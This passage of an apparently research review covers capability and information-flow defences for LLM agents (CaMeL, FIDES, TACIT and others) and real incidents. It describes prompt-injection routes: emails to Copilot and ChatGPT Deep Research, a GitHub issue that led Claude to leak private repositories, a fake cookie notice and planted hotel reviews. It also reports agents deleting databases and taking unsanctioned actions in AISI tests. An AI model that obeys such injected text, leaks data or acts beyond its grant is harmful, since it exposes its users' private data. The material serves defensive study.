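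ToolFence reduces the chance of such an error by having the model write the first list from the user's request alone. All five unauthorized calls it accepted came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as the new landlord's. The account number came from a permitted source, so checking its origin could not have blocked the calls.

MiniScope uses a solver instead of the language model to choose scopes, but the solver works from a plan the agent wrote. If injected text adds a deletion to the plan, the smallest sufficient set of scopes will include deletion, leaving the user as the only safeguard.

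Mellafe Zuvic proposes that no model should draft the policy, as with ScopeGate. AgentCap follows that approach, and its remaining failures show that people also leave gaps in policies. AgentCap's developers also built a program that checks a policy before use. In one of their own policies, it found two conflicting rules that prevented anyone from obtaining the right to delete a customer. A program can find such contradictions without knowing what the user wants, but it cannot tell whether the user would approve a permitted payment.

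### Blocking useful work

Narrow rules can also stop an agent from doing its job. AgentCap's developers ran Progent with GPT-4o on the same 949 attacks and the same 97 ordinary jobs. Without attacks, the agent completed 68.0% of the jobs with Progent, 78.4% with AgentCap and about 81% with no defence. Under attack, it completed 59.6% with Progent, 74.9% with AgentCap and 73.6% with no defence. The developers attribute Progent's losses to rules that allowed only the argument values the model had predicted.

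The comparison favours AgentCap because its developers wrote its policies by hand after reading descriptions of the benchmark's jobs, while Progent had to write rules for each job as it arrived. AgentCap's developers did finalise the policies before the tests. The result conflicts with Progent's report of little change in task success and is a reason to measure refusals separately from attacks.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) defines an *over-block rate* for a system that reveals risky tools only when a task needs them and a trusted source has authorized them. Among tasks that require authorization, it is the share that fail because the agent never saw a tool it legitimately needed. Overall task success can hide these failures, since agents also fail for reasons unrelated to their permissions.

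Defenders of narrower grants mainly reply that a system can add permissions during a task, and there is good evidence that this helps. When Li and colleagues stopped ToolFence from adding permissions in the test with Llama on ASB, utility under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% with no defence. Attack success hardly changed.

But anything that can approve a legitimate expansion can also approve a harmful one. In AgentLAB's long tasks, attackers spread their instructions over several records to make the harmful action look like a necessary step. This sometimes led ToolFence's reviewing model to grant overly broad permissions. Human reviewers have the weaknesses described earlier, including fatigue. Progent and MiniScope reduce the number of decisions, which should help, but neither has been tested with real users under attack.

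### Calls that add up

ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each refund separately, so many small refunds can still add up to a large loss. Progent's rules have the same weakness because they describe one call at a time.

The simplest solution is to limit how many times an agent can use a grant. ToolFence and AgentCap can both authorize one payment and refuse the next. However, ToolFence does not limit reads, so an agent could still copy a customer list one record at a time. A per-task limit also does not cap the total across tasks, and an attacker may be able to start a hundred tasks by sending a hundred emails.

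Calls can also be dangerous in combination, as in Willison's "lethal trifecta". Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that labelling tools by risk one at a time misses such sequences. AgentCap lets a policy forbid combinations of rights. In a customer service policy, its analysis program found that six of 28 pairs of rights were forbidden, and it found no way to hold both access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside.

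AgentCap converts a rule against three kinds of access together into rules against each pair. Applied to the trifecta, this would stop an agent from reading both private data and untrusted content even if it could not send anything out. The design by Parkinson and colleagues would forbid only the full set of three. It would also count past access, and subagents would inherit the record of it. Without such a record, an agent with short grants could get around a rule about combinations by reading a private file, letting that right expire and then obtaining the right to send. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested the design.

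Even this rule would block some ordinary work. An assistant that reads and replies to a user's mail needs all three kinds of access. To allow the reply but stop the leak, a system would need to identify which data the message contains.

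## Experiments with limits on where data and capabilities flow

Suppose a shop's agent may read customer records and send email to customers. A support ticket contains an instruction to look up one customer's home address and email it to another customer. A rule that checks each call separately allows both, because the agent often reads records and the recipient is a customer. The rule does not track the address as it moves from the result of the first call into the text of the second.

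A sandbox can miss the same leak when each operation stays within its boundary. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private file through a permitted file operation and sends its contents to a cloud model through a permitted network connection.

To stop such leaks, a system has to follow data from one call to the next. Information-flow control does this by attaching a label to each value and combining the labels whenever a program combines the values. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the usual rules. If *A*, *B* and *C* may read one document and *B*, *C* and *D* may read another, only the people on both lists may read a text made from the two:

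{*A*, *B*, *C*} ∩ {*B*, *C*, *D*} = {*B*, *C*}.

For trust, the system takes the union, because anyone who could write to either document may have influenced the result.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues, some of whom had built AgentDojo, presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models. A planning model receives the user's request but no outside text, and a reading model processes outside text but has no tools.

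Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate the design with an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting:

1. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, asks the reading model for Bob's address, and sends the message there.
2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the channel's messages.
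3. The reading model receives the messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with labels that record its *sources*, meaning where it came from, and its *readers*, meaning who may see it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter gives the call and its labels to a policy, an ordinary Python function that allows or refuses the call.

Text in the channel cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program before the messages were fetched. The text can still make the reading model return the attacker's address as Bob's, so CaMeL needs the labels as well as the two models. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients would refuse the call, but it would also refuse a call using Bob's real address, which came from the same messages. CaMeL can ask the user to confirm in such cases, according to the summary in *PolicySniff* (2026).

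CaMeL's developers call these labels "capabilities". *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) quotes a definition of them as "tags assigned to each individual value". A CaMeL label is a record that the interpreter consults. Unlike an object capability, it gives no right to use anything; the interpreter holds the rights to all the tools.

### How much work CaMeL completes

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. In the results that Odersky and colleagues reproduce for two models, one attack in 963 succeeded with OpenAI's o4-mini-high and none succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

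CaMeL is less impressive at completing tasks. In 2026, Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, without attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 others, the program ran but did not do what the user wanted, which a stronger planning model might fix. CaMeL's policies blocked at least 17 more, and a stronger model would not necessarily help with those.

Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, examines the planning model's program before it runs. It converts the program into a diagram of possible steps, and a model checker (software that searches every path through the diagram) looks for rule violations. The rules can cover whole sequences of steps, for example by requiring that someone approve the isolation of a computer before it happens. In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven faulty programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers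 had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL could not easily express. CaMeLoT relies on CaMeL for some checks, such as who can read a shared file at the moment the agent uses it.

Another follow-up, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), extends CaMeL to teams of agents and tests it with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

### What the labels add

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) used a proof assistant to analyse 25 small agent designs, some modelled on CaMeL. It compares each agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but never obeys outside text. An agent counts as secure if an injection reveals only what the attacker could also have learned from the reference agent. For example, if a user has told an assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar is not a leak, because a genuine request would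 have obtained it too. It would be a leak if the injection obtained her password reset code.

In one design, the plan reads Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, asks the reading model to write a reply, and sends the reply to the attacker. Without labels, an injection can make the reading model quote the notes in the reply, so separating the two models does not prevent this leak. With labels, the reply counts as private because the notes contributed to it, so the software refuses to send it, whether or not an injection influenced it.

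A leak can still get past labels that track only data. Suppose the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the reading model's answer. Both numbers are public, so both pass the check, but the choice between them can reveal a fact about the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels a value according to the decisions that led to it.

Dongol also proves that a much simpler rule, which needs no labels, makes the agent secure in his sense. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection produces a single call and that the attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. Under this rule, the agent can no longer send a reply after reading an email.

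### FIDES: hiding results from the planner

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which plans one tool call at a time, so it can adapt to some of what it finds. FIDES labels the conversation as well as the data. If a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents.

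Suppose a user wants a calendar event created if any of the last three emails contains a meeting request. FIDES stores the emails in a variable, and the planning model uses a separate reading model to check them for a request. The software restricts the answer to yes or no. If the answer is yes, the reading model extracts the details into a second variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool. An attacker can make the answer wrong but cannot fit an instruction into one word. The label also records the answer's type, so a policy can allow a yes or no from an untrusted email and still block free text.

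FIDES has two main rules. An action with consequences may go ahead only if trusted information led to it. A message may go out only if all its recipients are entitled to read the data in it. The second rule alone would not stop an injection from triggering a message, but it would limit what the message could reveal.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules off, and none against FIDES with its rules on. The table shows the share of ordinary jobs completed when there were no attacks.

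| Agent | Workspace (%) | Travel (%) | Banking (%) | Slack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The rules reduced the number of jobs agents completed, and hiding results reversed part of that loss. Under the same kind of rules, FIDES's completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's on average, and 16 points higher when both used OpenAI's o1. With GPT-4o, FIDES still completed far fewer jobs than the agent with no rules.

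AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave FIDES a correct label for every place an attack could appear. The result of zero successful attacks therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but a real mailbox has no list of the places where attacks will appear.

### TACIT: code that holds nothing

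TACIT, the system by Odersky and colleagues, applies its limits to the agent's code. The agent submits short Scala 3 programs, and the compiler checks each one before it runs. In TACIT, a capability, such as an open file, is close to an object capability in Miller's sense.

Scala can also record in a value's type which capabilities the value can reach, a feature called *capture checking*. A function that takes some text and writes it to the file `f` has the type

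`String ->{f} Unit`

The braces list the capabilities the function holds. A function of type `String -> Unit` holds none, so it cannot write to a file, contact a server or print. Programmers call such a function *pure*.

TACIT uses this to protect files in folders marked as classified. Reading one of these files returns its text inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code cannot take the text out. It can only give the wrapper a function through an operation called `map`, which accepts only pure functions. The wrapper applies the function to the text and wraps the result.

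The paper's main example is an agent that compares classified contracts and summarizes what has changed. It can read a document database and write to one output file. It also has a tool that finds differences between texts, and a separate model that writes summaries and has no tools or memory. In simplified form, the compiler would accept this code:

```scala
val report = oldText.aggregate(newText)
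  .map((a, b) => summarize(diff(a, b)))
```

The first line joins the two wrapped contracts into one wrapped pair. The function in the second line is pure because it uses only `diff` and `summarize`, which hold no capabilities. The report stays wrapped, and a separate operation can save it to a classified file.

The compiler would reject this line:

```scala
oldText.map(text => out.write(text))
```

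The function holds `out`, the output file, so the function's type is `Text ->{out} Unit`, which `map` does not accept. None of the code runs, whether the agent wrote the line by mistake or because a contract contained an instruction to write it.

If the agent prints the report, the user's terminal shows the summary, but the cloud model behind the agent receives only `Classified(****)`. The user can ask follow-up questions about the report without exposing it to that model.

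Capture checking also limits how long a grant lasts. A program requests access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any code that would let that access leave the block. In the tests, one agent's program failed to compile because it tried to return a list of open files from such a block. The grant works like a permission that expires after one step, although the agent still decides how much work to put in the block.

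### Tests of TACIT

For their main safety test, Odersky and colleagues used a software project with a folder of access keys, a database and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injections to make 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user asked for secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them.

With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed a secret in any of the 131 trials. When the same files were plain text, Sonnet revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. Ten of these 13 leaks followed a user's request, not an injection. With the wrapper, Sonnet still completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks and MiniMax 90.0%.

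The perfect score mainly shows that the software works as designed. The wrapper always prints as asterisks, so a leak would have required a fault in the compiler or the library. The test also checked only the agent's output for secrets, so it would have missed one leaked through timing.

AgentDojo allows a comparison with CaMeL. The table gives the share of jobs each system completed.

| Model | System | Banking (%) | Workspace (%) | Slack (%) | Travel (%) | Successful attacks |
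|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8 | 53.8 | 48.6 | 1.4 | 0 of 963 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 | 0 of 963 |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 | 1 of 963 |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 | 1 of 963 |

With o4-mini-high, TACIT's completion rate was about 29 percentage points below CaMeL's on workspace tasks and 21 points below on Slack tasks, so Odersky and colleagues are generous to TACIT in calling the rates comparable. They don't explain CaMeL's 1.4% completion rate on travel tasks with Gemini.

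These tests may also have used a looser version of the design than the contract example. The published payment tool requires no capability, and the instructions to the agents mention side effects inside functions given to `map`. Some of those functions may therefore have been able to take actions as well as calculate.

Writing typed code did not make agents much worse at other work. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations, three models' task completion rates were 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without. In the τ²-bench tests, the models had to rewrite at most 7.9% of their programs after an error, usually once.

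### What each design has to trust

TACIT's guarantee does not depend on the model that writes the code, which may be hostile. It does depend on:

- the Scala compiler, whose capture checking is still experimental;
- the TACIT library, including any parts that a programmer has declared safe without the compiler's check;
- the software that runs the compiled code;
- the local model that reads classified text.

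The compiler cannot check programs that the agent starts outside Scala, such as a version-control command. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox.

*Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) gives some formal support for the compiler's method. It contains a computer-checked proof that a mathematical model of capture checking enforces its types, but the proof does not cover the compiler's own code. Odersky and colleagues also say that a further proof would be needed to show that the restricted language they give to agents provides all its intended guarantees.

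CaMeL and FIDES assume more about the model. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), both assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy.

### How close they come to least authority

CaMeL's reading model comes close to least authority because it can only return a value, like the calculator that Cassie builds from Max's code. CaMeL's plan has far more authority, because it can name any tool and the interpreter supplies the right to use it. FIDES likewise offers its planning model the full list of tools at every step. Both systems greatly reduce the authority of a stranger who writes to the agent, but they leave the agent with many rights it does not need for its task.

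TACIT comes closer because each function holds only the capabilities its type lists. The starting grants can still be too broad, because in the published interface the agent's own code specifies the folder, commands or internet hosts to grant. An operator who wants tighter limits has to build them into the library. The contract example avoids this problem by supplying one database and one output file.

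None of the three can tell whether a permitted action is a good idea. In one AgentDojo task, FIDES had to change the user's password if a recent transaction looked suspicious. GPT-4o judged the transactions by their amounts without reading the descriptions, and changed the password. The password change broke no rule because the amounts were trusted data.

### When the instructions are in the data

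Some jobs cannot be planned without reading untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a letter from the landlord requires, the letter determines the steps. Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 jobs, including 7 of the 16 banking jobs, as ones where the right steps depend on what the agent reads. A yes-or-no question helps if the planner can guess the possible steps in advance, but not with an open-ended list of instructions, which is why FIDES blocks many of the banking jobs.

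The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planning model write the whole plan before seeing the screen, with branches for whatever might appear. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could see the screen as they worked.

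An attacker could also choose which of the plan's branches the agent followed. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already had a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake notice and went to the attacker's site without obeying any injected instruction. The researchers had left out CaMeL's data policies because a click at a point on the screen gives a policy little to check.

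One response is to let the agent look for a way around a refusal. *APPA* (2026) reports that Prudentia, a successor to FIDES, shows the planning model the labels and policies. The model can then either approve some untrusted data or ask a person. Asking a person brings back the approval prompt, though perhaps less often.

### Labels and interfaces that people must write

A correct rule can still fail if the data is labeled wrongly. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. They also mention raising a document's label to "trusted" after a detector finds no injection in it, and warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. TACIT protects files by folder, so a password saved in an ordinary folder doesn't get that protection.

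CaMeL's policies can also contain mistakes. *SPA* (2026) points out that when a system has a separate policy for each tool, its guarantees depend on every policy being correct and complete. In *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), written for a security company, Tallam and Miller expect organizations with hundreds of tools to accumulate duplicate and inconsistent policies.

TACIT needs typed interfaces as well as labels. The reusable part is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each τ²-bench customer service setting took a few hundred more. Odersky and colleagues say this is about the same size as the tool descriptions it replaces. Agents can help write the code, but someone who understands capture checking has to build the reusable part.

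### After the message reaches a person

All three systems allow the agent to report to its user, who can then do things that the agent cannot. Tallam and Miller give the example of a document with a hidden instruction to forward a file to an outside address. The agent includes the instruction in its summary, and the user follows it. The agent has made no forbidden call, but the document's author has caused the file to leave the company.

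The only attack that AgentDojo counted as successful against TACIT was a mild case of this. An attacker planted a recommendation for another hotel in a hotel's reviews. The agent booked the hotel the user had asked for, but the attack counted because the agent quoted the reviews and so mentioned the other hotel. Odersky and colleagues reasonably say that the policy permitted quoting the reviews, since they were public. But a user who changed the booking because of the recommendation would still have done what the attacker wanted.

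Costa and colleagues similarly treat replies to the user as harmless in their tests, though their design could check those too. Tallam and Miller propose that software scan every reply for suspicious instructions. That might catch crude cases, but it could miss a plausible false statement, which need not look like an instruction.

### Side channels

An agent can also leak a secret through how it acts. If a plan fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. An error that occurs only for certain values reveals something about those values, and the time a calculation takes may do the same.

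CaMeL's developers analysed several such leaks. According to *PolicySniff*, CaMeL's strict mode addresses the examples involving conditional requests and errors, and CaMeL programs cannot read the clock used in the timing example. TACIT turns errors into ordinary values that the wrapper can hide. Odersky and colleagues accept that an agent could still reveal one bit by making a calculation on classified data take longer for some contents than for others.

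In Dongol's analysis of the labelled design, blocking a message can still leak information about Alice's notes if an attacker can see the refused message and its contents. The leak disappears if the attacker sees only which tool the software refused.

FIDES does not try to stop leaks through the order or timing of calls. Costa and colleagues argue that a rule strong enough to stop leaks through an agent's choices would essentially forbid the agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret, and few useful assistants could work under that rule.

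## Incidents and surveys of deployed agents

The experiments described so far mostly used simulated mailboxes, invented customers and attacks written by researchers. Reports about products in use show what companies let agents access. Most of the well-documented cases are demonstrations by security researchers, with no known victims. The theft of access tokens from the software company Salesloft did real harm, but nothing in the investigators' account suggests that a language model's behaviour contributed to it.

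### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organization's data. It can search the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and only people inside the organization can use it. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) reports that his research group, Aim Labs, found that an outsider could still obtain data through Copilot by sending the user an email.

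The outsider had no permission to use Copilot or read the company's files. But if Copilot later retrieved the email while answering an unrelated question from the user, the model followed the instructions in it. Its answer then caused the user's browser to send private data to an outside server, and the user did not have to click on anything. The leaked data could include anything Copilot was working with at the time, such as the conversation so far and any documents it had fetched.

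The outsider's authority depended on both the model and the browser, and Microsoft had safeguards on both. A classifier meant to detect injected instructions missed the email. Copilot's web page limited which servers the browser could contact automatically, but the approved servers included Microsoft services that would contact other servers on request. The list of approved servers correctly recorded the browser's permissions, but the browser's authority extended to any server those services could reach.

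Ravia compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights even when someone with fewer rights starts it. That makes Copilot a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and, according to Ravia, confirmed that it had affected no customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores measure how serious an attack could be, not how likely it was. Ravia knows of no setting that would have let administrators prevent the leak, so customers who wanted to grant narrower access may have had no way to do so. He recommends a protective product that Aim Labs developed, so the disclosure also promoted that product.

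*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent had permission to read a Gmail account and visit websites, and an email led it to send data from the inbox to an outside site. The request carrying the data came from the service's servers, not the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own machines might not have detected it. Researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There was no public evidence of victims.

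### A public bug report and private files

GitHub, a code-hosting service, offers an MCP server that lets agents work with a user's repositories. The server acts through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, so one connection can cover both public and private repositories.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how a stranger could make an agent leak a user's private data. Anyone on GitHub can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers posted one containing a prompt injection, then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the user's private repositories and published some of their contents in the public one, including the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

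The agent had permission for every call it made. The stranger had permission only to post an issue, but gained authority to read private files because the model read the issue and could also reach those files. Claude Desktop, the application used in the demonstration, by default asks the user to confirm each call. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" instead, and the demonstration applies most directly to them.

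The researchers argue that GitHub could not solve the problem alone, because the server's code worked as intended. They recommend giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs. They also published a rule, enforced by their own software, that blocks any call to a second repository in the same session. Either measure would have stopped this leak, since the user's request concerned only the public repository. The session rule would block legitimate work that involves two repositories, such as copying a fix from one to the other.

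In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a partial safeguard that checks tool calls involving public repositories for credentials, such as access tokens. It could stop an agent from publishing a token, but it is not designed to recognize a salary or someone's plan to move abroad.

### A package name and a cloud role

Amazon's AgentCore service includes Code Interpreter, a sandbox where an agent can run programs. A customer can attach a *role* to the sandbox, which gives programs inside it a set of permissions in the customer's cloud account. The programs use these permissions through temporary credentials.

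*A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports on research by Sergio Garcia of the security company BeyondTrust. Amazon's software development kit has a function that installs a Python package in the sandbox. The caller is supposed to choose only the package's name, but the function inserted that name into a shell command without checking it properly, so a specially constructed name could also run other commands. Those commands could obtain the role's credentials and use every permission the customer had given the role.

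Anyone who could influence the package name might therefore gain authority over the customer's cloud account. As with `cp`, the caller supplied only text, and a program with broader rights acted on it.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) needed two attempts to fix the flaw. It released a stricter check in April 2026, but Garcia found a way around it. A version released in July makes the shell treat the name as plain text. AWS published its notice about the original flaw, *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), in June. For customers who cannot upgrade, AWS (2026) advises against passing untrusted or model-generated input to the function, which severely limits its use because it exists to let agents install packages.

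The fixes prevent a package name from running commands, but each customer still decides what the role can do. A role that can read one folder exposes much less than one that can administer the whole account, and a sandbox with no role has no role credentials to steal. One analyst told Smith that the sandbox had held. It had confined the commands, but credentials found inside a sandbox can be useful outside it.

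The flaw probably matters most in applications that let outsiders influence package names but not the code that runs. An agent that can run any code in the sandbox may already be able to reach the same credentials.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Salesloft makes Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. Salesloft held the OAuth tokens that let Drift use these customers' Salesforce accounts.

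An investigation by the security firm Mandiant, summarized in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used the tokens from at least 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

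The customers had given access to Drift, but the tokens also worked for the thief. This was ordinary credential theft, and it could have happened in much the same way if Drift had been a simple contact form with the same connections. The incident still shows how much access a company may give to an AI product that does a modest job.

Cloudflare (2025), one of the affected companies, used Drift to let website visitors contact it. With Drift's credential, the thief could list the kinds of records in Cloudflare's Salesforce account and copy the text of its support cases. The final export took just over three minutes. A contact chatbot seems unlikely to need to export every support case, although the integration may have had other uses.

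Some customers had pasted credentials into their support requests. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which let programs use its services. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of them. The right to read support cases could therefore have led to authority over some customers' Cloudflare accounts. Miller and colleagues had warned about this weakness in rights that consist of data.

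SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) traces the chain of access behind the theft. Salesloft kept secrets for its cloud systems in GitHub, so an intruder in GitHub could reach those systems and use the tokens stored in them to access customers' Salesforce accounts. A customer reviewing its own Salesforce permissions could have seen Drift's access but not Salesloft's internal arrangements. CyberScoop reported that, when Salesloft published Mandiant's findings, the company had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or why the company stored the tokens in the cloud.

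Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September. It also replaced credentials, shortened sessions on its internal systems and reduced privileges to the lowest level each function needed.

Cloudflare recommends giving outside products only the access they need and accepting their requests only from known IP addresses. Salesloft had a list of the addresses that Drift's traffic should come from, and it published other addresses that the thief had used. A token restricted to Drift's addresses would not have worked from those other addresses. But the thief had been inside Drift's cloud systems and might have been able to send requests from there, so the restriction might not have stopped the thief.

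Sophos (2025), another security company, used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, and said that this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Larsen and colleagues found that the thief also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but could not have reached any account not connected to Drift. This is some of the clearest evidence from a real incident that narrower grants limit damage, although it shows only that a stolen token could not access an account it did not cover.

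### Agents that caused damage themselves

Agents can also cause damage without an attacker. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) mentions mistakes by deployed agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes the damage to tools that let the agents take irreversible actions. Whether such an agent had excess authority depends on its job. An agent that only writes reports doesn't need the right to delete data. One that removes expired records does, but it might need to delete only certain records, or only after someone has made a backup.

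The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access, and in July 2026 the agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

### The tools that developers download

Stein also conducted the largest census of agent tools. He collected public MCP servers from GitHub and Smithery, a directory of such servers, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check that each entry was a server. From 73,338 candidates, he kept 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

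The model sorted the tools into those that read information, those that analyse it, and *action tools*, which change something outside the agent, such as by editing files, sending emails or controlling a web browser. Fourteen people with advanced training in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time.

Action tools made up 36% of all the tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. The share for general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run arbitrary code, rose from 41% to 50%. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

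Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download records, and he counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has one tool for reading a calendar and four for changing it, a single download adds four uses of action tools, even if the agent only reads the calendar. The count also misses private tools and many remote servers. Stein cautions that the count may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, not what companies use every day.

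The census describes the tools that agents may have, but not the accounts those tools run under. Two developers might install the same file-editing server, one under an account that can open only a single folder and the other under an administrator's account. The census would count both installations the same way, although the second gives the agent far more authority.

There is less evidence about those accounts. Surapani and colleagues cite work by Bühler and colleagues showing that MCP servers frequently run with broad access to the computer that hosts them. Broad access is not necessarily excessive, because a tool that searches a whole disk needs to read all of it. Identifying excessive access requires comparing each tool's permissions with what its job requires, as Zhu and colleagues did for connectors to ChatGPT and Claude. They found six connectors with overly broad permissions, which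 shows that the problem exists in widely used products but not how common it is among MCP servers in general.

### What companies say about their agents

Company surveys cover private deployments that a public census misses, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said that AI was now deciding or doing things on its own that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. This doesn't mean that 70% let agents act without human approval in general, since a company could answer yes because it had stopped checking an assistant's meeting invitations. Only about three in ten respondents would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production system with nobody checking its work.

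In a survey by the security company Darktrace, 70% of security professionals said that AI in their security operations could act only with human approval, and 14% said that it could take some actions independently. The other survey's 70% figure means almost the opposite, but the two results are compatible because Darktrace asked only about security operations, while the other survey asked whether companies had relaxed their approval rules for AI anywhere.

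Answers about oversight also changed with the wording of the question. In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers, 84% said they could see how AI systems accessed data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 46% of organizations could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days.

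More respondents seem to favour narrow access than rely on it. Most of the 1,100 decision-makers agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when they had to name their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, the least popular option. An executive at Illumio, a security company, told Zorz that organizations postpone strict limits until they understand an agent better, and then rarely impose them.

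Cequence, which sells protection for AI agents, found a larger gap in a 2026 survey it conducted with the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. In that survey, 94% of IT and security leaders trusted that their agents did not have too much access, but only 33% reported enforcing limits on that access. Respondents included chief information officers, security chiefs and IT directors, according to SecurityBrief UK. The gap does not show that 61% of companies have over-privileged agents, because an agent without an enforced limit may still have been given only the access it needs.

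Several other surveys also come from companies that sell security products. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) uses a survey of 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers that Okta commissioned from Apprize360. All the workers had used AI in the previous three months, so the survey cannot measure how common AI use is among workers in general. *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a survey for Apono of 250 senior security professionals at organizations with at least 250 employees. Most said they were slowing their agent projects. This need not conflict with the finding that 70% of companies had relaxed approval rules, since a company can delay new agents while giving existing ones more freedom.

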